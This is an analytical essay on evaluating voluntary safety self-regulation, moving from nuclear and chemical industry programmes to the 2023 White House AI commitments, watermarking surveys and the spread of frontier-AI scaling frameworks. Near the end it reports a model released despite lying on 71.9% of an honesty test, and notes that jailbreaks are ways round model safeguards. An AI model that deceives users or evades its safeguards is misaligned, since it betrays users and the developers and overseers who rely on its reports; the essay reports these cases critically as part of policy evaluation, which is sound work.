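2. INPO sets standards for running a plant and sends a team to each site roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, who watch people at work as well as reading documents.
3. The team reports its findings to the plant's managers, and INPO gives the plant a rating. The public does not see it.
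4. At an annual meeting, INPO shows the ratings to the assembled chief executives, so each of them learns whose plants are at the bottom.
5. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner more to insure.
6. Behind all this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can order a plant to shut. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

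The standard account of why this worked is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, published in 1994 and based on well over 100 interviews. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said after Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Another serious accident anywhere could bring new restrictions on every reactor in the country. In the earlier formula, $B$ was very large, so even a company with a small share of it had good reason to care how other companies ran their plants.

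A shared fate was not enough by itself, since chemical companies had one too. King and Lenox draw on Rees to identify other differences between the industries. INPO had fewer companies to watch, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator could share what it knew without losing customers to a rival. The NRC was also what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ready to act against a company that ignored its peers.

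| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 180 members, and many more chemical firms outside | Every US operator, a few dozen companies |
| Inspection | Each company assessed itself | Visiting teams, including staff from other operators |
| Sanctions | A threat of expulsion that the association never carried out | Embarrassment before other chief executives, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator |
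| State backing | Pollution laws, but no agency behind the codes | A regulator that can shut a plant |

An evaluator can't tell from the table which row matters most, because the two programmes differ on every row. Responsible Care's later history helps somewhat, because the association added outside audits while changing little else. This had no measurable effect, which suggests that inspection needs to be backed by a sanction, or at least a standard for results, to work.

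### Evaluating a programme that everyone has joined

In explaining why they chose to study Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention in their draft that almost every firm in other concentrated industries tends to join such a programme at about the same time. That makes the programme's effect hard to identify. A difference-in-differences study needs non-participants for comparison, and every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO.

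The usual substitute is a long time series, which uses the industry's own past as the comparison. In its simplest form the evaluator fits

$$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t-T)D_t + e_t,$$

where $Y_t$ is the outcome in year $t$, the programme starts in year $T$, and $D_t$ is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. The starting level is $a$ and the earlier trend is $b$. Any sudden jump at the start appears in $c$, any change in the trend appears in $d$, and $e_t$ is the variation left over.

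Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency shutdowns per reactor had been falling by 0.2 each year and stood at 7 when the programme started. Ten years later they are at 3. The old trend would have brought them down to 7 − (10 × 0.2) = 5, so the estimated effect is 2 fewer shutdowns per reactor, half of the total fall.

Barnett and King's study of share prices has a similar design, covering nearly five years before Bhopal, five years between Bhopal and Responsible Care, and eleven years afterwards. The middle period separates the effect of the crisis from that of the programme. Evaluations of INPO have no such gap, because the operators founded it within months of the accident, while the regulator was also changing. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements and the stricter regulation and enforcement that followed 1979 with whatever safety culture the industry had.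 A break in the trend around 1980 is as consistent with that explanation as with an effect of INPO.

Differences in timing could help separate INPO's effect from that of national rules. INPO could not visit every plant at once, so an evaluator could check whether each plant improved after its own first inspection. A national rule would tend to improve all the plants together. But if INPO went to the worst plants first, they might have improved anyway, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. King and Lenox saw the heaviest polluters improve fastest and thought this might be part of the reason. Plants might also improve while preparing for their first visit, which would hide some of INPO's effect.

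An evaluator can also use differences in how much pressure INPO put on each plant, such as how much the plant's insurance premium depended on its rating, or how often INPO returned. Differences in the strength of a rival cause, such as government regulation, are just as useful. The Nation describes a Republican Congress targeting nuclear regulation in the 1990s, while INPO carried on as before. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors kept falling through that decade, which fits INPO's influence better than the regulator's. But electricity markets were opening to competition in the same years, which gave owners a new reason to keep their reactors running.

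Similar reactors in other countries offer an imperfect comparison group. Three Mile Island led to changes abroad too, and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world set up an association with peer reviews much like INPO's. The association began work in 1989, so foreign reactors are a reasonably good comparison for less than ten years.

Severe accidents are too rare to show whether INPO worked. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, from the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC member saying in 1985 that the commission put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. None happened in the United States in that time. Suppose the forecast was right for an industry that stopped improving, and that INPO's work cut the chance to 10%. Twenty years without a severe accident would then be 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if INPO worked as if it did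 not. Someone who started out 50% confident that INPO worked should end up about 64% confident, before accounting for the regulator's role in preventing accidents.

POGO's main complaint is that the NRC had largely given way to the industry. If that is right, stricter regulation is a less likely explanation for the safety gains, which strengthens the case for crediting INPO. But the threat of NRC action would also have been weaker than Rees's account suggests, which makes it harder to explain why operators obeyed INPO.

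There is fairly good evidence that INPO changed how companies ran their plants. Rees's interviews support it, and the threat to each operator was real. The evidence that INPO caused most of the improvement in safety is much weaker. Outsiders could test that claim better with the ratings for each plant and year, but INPO keeps those private, partly so that operators will be frank with its inspectors.

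### Would the nuclear model work for AI?

There are even fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear operators, and they may share a reputation in much the same way. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry. Each large developer would bear a substantial part of that damage, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally owned jointly by the main developers. The insurer would have a financial reason to inspect them all, as the nuclear insurer does. Trout doesn't expect this to happen unless governments make such insurance compulsory.

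Competition is the biggest objection. Nuclear operators had little to gain from a rival's secrets, whereas Trout says AI developers are in an existential race for market share. A developer that lets a competitor's engineers watch its staff at work could lose its lead. Independent inspectors would reduce that risk, but they would lack the current working knowledge that operators' staff bring to an INPO visit.

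AI inspectors would also have fewer settled standards to work from than nuclear inspectors, because nuclear plants change slowly and experienced operators broadly agree on good practice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point to disagreement about AI's risks, its fast and uncertain development, and the difficulty of detecting it. Many of the works reviewed concern weapons and treaties, but the first two objections also apply to an AI version of INPO. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

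It would also be harder to get every AI developer to join. No company can run an American reactor without a licence, so INPO always knew whom to recruit. An AI developer abroad could stay out and still cause an accident that damages the whole industry, as Chernobyl damaged nuclear operators in the West.

Finally, the companies police themselves under the White House accord of September 2026, and no agency has a power over them like the NRC's power to shut down a plant. Until one does, Responsible Care is the closer precedent, even though the number of companies looks more like INPO's.

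## The 2023 White House commitments: scoring companies against their promises

King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care because American law required both groups to report their toxic releases. No such record existed for AI developers when seven of them made safety promises to the White House in July 2023. Researchers checking whether the companies kept their promises had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

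The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm.
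2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, including by insiders.
4. Give outsiders a reason to find and report faults.
5. Help people to tell whether AI generated an image or a recording.
6. Report publicly what each model can and can't do, and what people should and shouldn't use it for.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
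8. Use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering similar issues came into force. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported that some of the promises involved outside oversight, but that the pledge did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

The July text also had a large gap, because its promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. Under a literal reading, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader never had to red-team anything. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

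### From promises to points

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the pledge. A company got a point only if its own public documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

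The researchers collected company blog posts, technical reports, policies and bug bounty terms dated up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. When an indicator applied to a specific model, they scored the company's flagship. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

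The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous. Two people who each awarded points at random to 53% of the combinations would agree about half the time, so the scorers were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The team attributes the disagreements to vague wording in the pledge and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

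In the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, the mean score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The mean for securing model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies on zero. A later version puts the overall mean at 53.3%, with Anthropic on 80%, Google on 77%, Microsoft on 73% and Apple last on 13%. Its averages for each commitment are:

| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score |
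|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 23% |
| Reporting of faults by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% for watermarking is misleading. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produces images or audio, and Wang and colleagues gave them all four points automatically. The eight companies that had such models averaged 84%.

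Palantir's score shows how much these automatic points can matter. In the later version, the team also gave Palantir all three points for weight security because it did not consider the company a frontier developer. Those three points account for the rise from 17% to 23% on that commitment. Palantir scored 14 out of 30 overall (47%), but seven of those points were automatic. On the 23 indicators that applied to it, Palantir scored seven (30%).

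The totals also depend on how many indicators each commitment happens to have. Public reporting has seven indicators and weight security has three, so publishing a thorough report on a model earns more than twice as many points as protecting its weights from theft. Meta, for example, scored 67% overall despite scoring zero on weight security.

### How a bug bounty became a point

The fourth commitment is one of the more concrete. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to include AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting faults. Wang and colleagues turned this commitment into two indicators, one for each option.

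Adobe already ran a bounty programme and had extended it to Firefly, its image generator. It earned the point for including AI systems but not the one for setting up a new programme, so it scored 50%. Salesforce said that its bounty programme helped to prevent AI-powered attacks, but did not say that the programme covered its own AI systems. It scored zero, although it had publicly claimed to have met this commitment.

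Salesforce's score seems fair, but Adobe's is too low. The pledge joined its two options with "or", and Adobe did one of them, so it arguably kept the whole promise. Under the published scoring, the 16 companies average 34% for this commitment. If either option is enough for full marks, eight companies get them and the average rises to 50%.

OpenAI received both points. It got one of them for expanding its bounty to include issues with its models, with the company's 2023 announcement of the programme as the source. But a year after the pledge, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded such issues, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. Bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman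 thought that even such a narrow scheme arguably complied, because the promise was so vague.

The same promise can score high or low depending on how strictly the scorer reads it. With yes-or-no scoring, a broad bug bounty can also earn the same point as one that excludes the most dangerous faults.

### Did the pledge change anything?

Wang and colleagues measured what companies had disclosed by one date. This is useful for judging whether the public can see that companies kept their promises, but it doesn't show what the promises caused.

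Companies earned some points for things they did before signing the pledge. The search tool covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures and about 18 months before Apple's. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of its role in an industry task force, and the source for that role dates from 2019. Other points probably reflect commercial interest. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage.

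The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%, and two extra months under the pledge would not explain most of that 24-point gap. Even if the July group had started from zero and gained all 69 points after signing, it would have gained about 4 points a month, or 8 points in two months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect rather than an effect of the pledge.

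Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and they are the six highest scorers, with a mean of 74%. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the forum and scored 37%, below the average for the September group. This suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early, though one company is weak evidence. The forum may also have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

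Wang and colleagues are open about most of these limits. They acknowledge that:

- a company may have kept a promise without publishing any evidence, since only the sixth commitment required it to publish anything;
- revealing too much about how a company protects its weights could make them easier to steal, so a low score there may partly reflect sensible secrecy;
- yes-or-no indicators lose information;
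- some promises, such as protecting children, are too vague to score consistently. Meta got that point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

They also recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their behaviour. The public documents could not show what companies would have done without it.

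Wang and colleagues argue for scoring anyway because the companies made these promises in public and have often said they support transparency. A company can raise its score by publishing more, and using only companies' own statements treats them all alike. Each of the three weight-security practices had been disclosed by at least one developer, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. The researchers also cite a study which found that scores from an older index of technology companies gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information.

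Checking promises is useful because a government that relies on a company to test for biological risks needs to know whether the tests happen, even if the company would have run them without a pledge. Later researchers can also use the 480 scores and their published justifications as a baseline for measuring change.

### A study that could find the effect

A difference-in-differences study needs four averages, and Wang and colleagues supply one of them, the signatories' 53% at the end of 2024. A researcher could try to recover the other three from web archives.

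The researcher would collect each signatory's public pages as they stood in June 2023, just before the pledge, and score them on the same 30 indicators. Scoring pages from an earlier date, such as December 2022, would show whether scores were already rising. The researcher would do the same for developers that never signed, at all three dates. Removing names and dates from the documents would help, because scorers then could not tell which ones came from signatories after the pledge.

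Suppose, with invented numbers, that signatories rose from 30% to 53% and non-signatories from 20% to 35%. The estimated effect would be 23 − 15 = 8 percentage points, about a third of the signatories' apparent gain.

Some indicators would be much easier to reconstruct than others:

| Indicators | Evidence from before July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Public reporting (7) and bug bounties (2) | Good. Model reports carry dates, and archives may hold old bounty terms. |
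| Watermarking and provenance (4) | Fair. Open-source code has a dated history, and original image files may still contain their marks. |
| Red-teaming (3), societal research (4) and society's challenges (3) | Mixed. Papers and launch reports describe some of this work, but the criteria are vague. |
| Information sharing (4) | Mixed. Membership lists help, but the two bodies behind most of these points did not exist before the pledge. |
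| Model weight security (3) | Poor. Companies published little, and silence doesn't mean they did nothing. |

The nine indicators in the top row would make a reasonable smaller study. It would still measure an effect on disclosure rather than practice, because a company that first described its old testing routine in 2024 would appear to have improved.

Finding suitable non-signatories would be harder. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) uses one indicator to compare four signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) with four non-signatories (xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). But xAI launched in the same month as the pledge, so it has almost no earlier record, and the other three are Chinese companies under different laws. Most of the leading American developers had signed, which leaves smaller companies such as Midjourney and Runway for a comparison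 within the United States.

The number of companies is also small. Signatories' scores had a standard deviation of 19.5 points. If changes over time varied as much, a study of 16 signatories and 16 outsiders could not reliably distinguish an effect smaller than about 14 points from chance. It could detect or rule out a very large effect of the pledge, but would probably miss a modest one.

### Counting marked images across the industry

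A researcher can start with the products people use instead of the companies that signed. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 AI image generators for the kind of marking that the fifth commitment describes.

The researchers chose ten products from the top Google results for "AI image generation", all from companies that run their own models. Another 30 came from the top results in Google and Apple's App Store, and mostly used other companies' models. The last ten were popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. The researchers made at least two images with each product, one of "A PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched each product's documentation, any available code and the image files for signs of a machine-readable mark,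 such as an invisible watermark or a label in the file's metadata.

They found marks in 19 of the 50 products (38%), and 14 (28%) marked every image tested. Only 8% automatically put a visible label on the deepfake.

| Type of product | Products with some machine-readable marking |
|---|---|
| Runs the company's own model | 8 of 10 |
| Uses another company's model through an interface | 6 of 15 |
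| On Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Uses an undisclosed model under its own brand | 3 of 15 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues describe the 38% as adequate marking, but doubt that much of it would satisfy the European Union's AI Act, because metadata is easy to remove. The 38% could also be too low, because they may have missed watermarks that companies did not disclose, and had to save some images in ways that could have removed the metadata.

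The survey's results can be sorted by who signed the White House pledge, though it was not designed to study the pledge. All five products run by signatories (ChatGPT, Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio) marked their images, compared with 14 of the other 45 (31%). The gap is smaller between similar products. Among companies running their own models, all four signatories marked images, as did four of the six non-signatories, including Midjourney and xAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies may mark images for their own reasons, such as keeping AI-generated pictures out of their social networks and training data.

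The survey is better evidence of spread than a score for signatories can be, because it includes companies that made no commitments and follows models into other firms' products. For example, Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI the point for watermarking visual content, and the company's own DreamStudio did mark its images. But when Rijsbosch and colleagues used Stability AI's open models through Hugging Face, they found no marks. Watermarking had not spread with the models, and many small apps are built on models from Stability AI and a few other developers.

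A count of products can also make marking look rarer than it is, since ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure phone app. Suppose the signatories' five products made 70% of all AI images and marked every one, while 31% of the remaining images carried a mark. Then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 79% of AI images would be marked. The share of images matters most for judging whether a typical AI image online is marked. The count of products may be more relevant to deliberate deception, because a forger needs only one convenient generator that leaves no mark.

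The other half of the fifth commitment was a promise to build tools that can recognise a company's own output. In August 2026 the news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 large providers for such tools, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector correctly identified all the images from its own generator. These results can't be compared with the 38%, because a product can mark its images without giving the public any way to read the marks.

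Since 2 August 2026, California and the EU have both had rules on marking and detecting AI output, though the EU gave systems already on its market until 2 December to start marking (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to watermark Claude's output worldwide as the EU rules took effect. The Future of Life Institute had found no text watermark at Anthropic the year before. Someone who scored the company in 2023 and again in late 2026 would see a clear improvement, but the timing suggests that the law caused it, not the White House pledge, which never covered text.

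The new laws may not make the marks much easier to evaluate. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that the EU's rules require neither a shared test nor an independent audit of the marks. On the day the extra time ran out, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that large companies still had trouble letting the public check whether their tools had written a text.

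Repeating the survey of 50 image generators now would show how far marking has spread, but it could not separate the pledge's effect from the law's. A repeat in early 2026 would have been better, but still imperfect, because the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and the makers of some of the 19 products with marks in the original survey may already have been preparing for it.

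## Anthropic's scaling policy: tracing one company's influence on the others

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and every other developer could read it the same day. An evaluator therefore cannot compare companies that were exposed to the policy with companies that were not, as one could compare signatories and non-signatories to see whether a pledge changed image generators. To find out whether the policy caused similar ones elsewhere, the evaluator has to work from dates, documents and the memories of the people involved.

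### If a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place

The policy committed Anthropic to having certain safeguards ready if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stricter protection against misuse and against theft of its weights. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it could not yet tell what such advanced models would require.

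Under its scaling policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay new models if the safeguards were not ready in time. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) later set out four ways in which it had hoped the policy would work:

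1. Inside the company, safeguards would become requirements for training and launching models, so staff would develop them faster.
2. Other companies would introduce similar policies, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". These might become industry standards or shape the law.
3. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments that the risk was real.
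4. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could build alone, governments would see the danger and help.

Apart from the effect on its own staff, these were all hopes for systemic change.

### Anthropic's own verdict

Anthropic published its assessment of the policy on 24 February 2026, together with version 3.0. It thinks the policy made it build better safeguards. To meet ASL-3, which is mainly about chemical and biological weapons, it developed classifiers that check users' prompts and the model's outputs and block dangerous material. It switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and considers their cost reasonable.

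Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". It adds that some companies now use classifiers like its own, and that the ideas behind these voluntary policies helped inform new rules in California, New York and the EU.

The thresholds created much less agreement about risk than Anthropic had hoped. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also left the question open, and more powerful models tend to appear before such studies finish. A company that is unsure whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a weak case for asking everyone else to act. Meanwhile, governments moved slowly and prioritised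 competitiveness and growth.

The undefined upper levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, had also become a problem. Protecting a model from the most capable state hackers may be impossible without help from national security agencies, according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites. Anthropic could have defined the two levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

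Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer implies that Anthropic will pause alone if it can't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks, which outside reviewers examine in some circumstances.

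A company has an interest in taking credit for its competitors' good behaviour, although Anthropic also admits failures. Its claim about OpenAI and Google DeepMind is a good one to check because it includes a time limit.

### How the frameworks spread

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments |
| September 2023 | The British technology secretary asks leading developers to publish their safety policies |
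| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, then called ARC Evals, publishes its case for such policies |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI describes the framework it is developing |
| 27 October 2023 | The British government publishes its own guidance, and the companies publish their replies |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
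| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
| February 2025 | Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul frameworks |
| January 2026 | California's law begins to require frameworks |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy |

OpenAI's framework came 90 days after Anthropic's policy and had a similar structure. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, release only models rated medium or below, and stop developing a model if it couldn't bring the risk below critical.

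Google DeepMind took 241 days, about eight months, so the phrase fits only loosely. Even then, Google DeepMind (2024) described the framework as exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025.

Most of the other companies took longer still. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did. METR also lists 11 besides Anthropic: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies, including Anthropic's. METR (2025) added the other nine in March 2025, soon after the Paris deadline.

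That deadline came from the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which each company promised a framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each had to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. They could change their approach as the science developed, but had to publish their reasons. Nine of the 11 followers were among the 16 original signatories.

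Governments then wrote the idea into law. California's statute requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which must describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks. The EU's code of practice, which spells out the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Williams and Freund think the companies' frameworks were a foundation for all three.

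### Process tracing: what each explanation predicts

The dates fit Anthropic's claim reasonably well, but they would look much the same if something else had prompted all these companies to act. Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by comparing the evidence with what each rival explanation predicts.

If Anthropic's policy prompted OpenAI's framework, someone at OpenAI must have known of the policy, or of plans for it, before the company decided to write its own. Political scientists call this a hoop test, meaning that failing it rules an explanation out. Passing this one doesn't prove much, since nearly everyone in the field soon knew about Anthropic's policy.

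Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, is hard to explain unless Anthropic influenced the other company. An example would be a memo in which an OpenAI manager asks for a framework because Anthropic has one. Finding such a memo would almost settle the question, but not finding one means little, because people rarely write such things down and companies rarely release them.

Three rival explanations deserve the same treatment:

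| Explanation | Evidence it must predict | Evidence that only it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example | The others decided to write frameworks after learning of Anthropic's policy | A memo that gives Anthropic's policy as the reason, or a draft that copies features found nowhere else |
| British government requests before the Bletchley summit of November 2023 | Companies decided after the government approached them | An internal request for a framework so that the company has something to send to London |
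| METR's advocacy | METR's ideas reached each company before it decided | Unpublished METR advice that reappears in a company's first draft |
| A common response to political pressure | Companies published close to summits or threatened laws | Plans from before mid-2023 that cite possible regulation and mention none of the other three |

These explanations don't exclude one another. Anthropic could have supplied the model for a document that companies wrote because a government wanted one.

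The British request is well documented. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) asked for policies in nine areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling", and lists replies from seven companies. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes such scaling as deciding in advance which risks to monitor and at what level of danger a developer would slow down or pause. This closely resembles Anthropic's policy. The government says only that it made the request in September, so the request may have come before or after Anthropic published its policy.

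But the request can't have been enough by itself. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Inflection were among the seven companies that replied, yet the first three did not appear in METR's comparison until 2025, and Inflection still had no framework late that year. Anthropic's example can't have been enough on its own either, because all four companies could read its policy. The Seoul deadline is a better explanation for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. METR says that IBM and Samsung, which it does not count among the twelve, also published similar documents in response to Seoul.

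METR may have originated the idea of responsible scaling policies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, but METR had already been consulting "several parties" about such policies and expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong one within a few months. METR also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, for help with the framing. METR now says it introduced the concept in 2023. If so, Anthropic was the first to adopt METR's idea, and some of Anthropic's apparent influence on the other companies may be METR's.

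The wording of the documents is another clue. METR used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. A month later, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* listed the same term among the dangers. This suggests that OpenAI drew on METR's work, but Anthropic's first policy also used the term, so OpenAI may have taken it either directly from METR or through Anthropic.

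The evidence on Google DeepMind is clearer. Its first framework was "informed by the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's phrase. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced it four days before the Seoul summit opened, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it there. If Google DeepMind had been responding only to Anthropic, it would have had no particular reason to choose that week. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) links to work by the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, in that order. So Anthropic had some influence on at least the later version, but so did the other four.

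Companies' statements about their own motives are less reliable. In October 2023, OpenAI (2023) described the framework it was developing in an update, prepared for the British summit, on its White House commitments. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted the same framework as progress on promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, although OpenAI had published the framework five months before the Seoul summit. Companies seem to credit their policies to whichever audience they are addressing.

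This evidence suggests that Anthropic's example helped shape the early frameworks and perhaps made them appear sooner. The Seoul commitments probably did more than Anthropic's example to bring in the other nine companies. Anthropic may deserve some indirect credit for those too, if the governments that drafted the Seoul text learned from its policy what they could reasonably ask for. Interviews with people who worked on that text in 2024 could test this, as could the dates of each company's first draft.

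### A worked update

Evaluators can use Bayes' rule to make this kind of judgement more explicit. Let $H$ be the claim that OpenAI would not have published a framework by the end of 2023 without Anthropic's policy. Suppose an evaluator starts 40% confident in $H$ (all probabilities here are invented).

The evidence $E$ is that OpenAI linked its planned framework to the White House commitments and the British summit. If $H$ is true, the evaluator gives this a 60% chance, because a company may prefer to credit a government rather than a competitor. If $H$ is false, the chance is 90%. Then

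$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.24}{0.78} \approx 31\%.$$

The evaluator becomes somewhat less confident that Anthropic's policy was necessary. The change is small because OpenAI might well have made the same statement either way.

A memo crediting Anthropic would be far stronger evidence. Suppose a thorough search had a 20% chance of finding one if $H$ is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Finding the memo would raise the evaluator's confidence from 31% to 90%, whereas finding nothing would lower it only to 26%. Other people could reasonably choose different numbers, and writing them down shows exactly where they disagree.

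### Twelve documents and very uneven practice

Even if Anthropic caused all the other frameworks, that would show only that the practice of publishing such documents had spread. METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. By its count in December 2025, six policies contained all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contained four.

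Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although all four had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control. An evaluation that only counted published frameworks would rate them the same as Anthropic.

Some frameworks were also late. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes xAI's first draft, from February 2025, as mostly placeholders. The fuller version, which followed in August, barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

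Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises and is critical of the companies. The group has found disputed cases at other companies too. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators thought the text was clear, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

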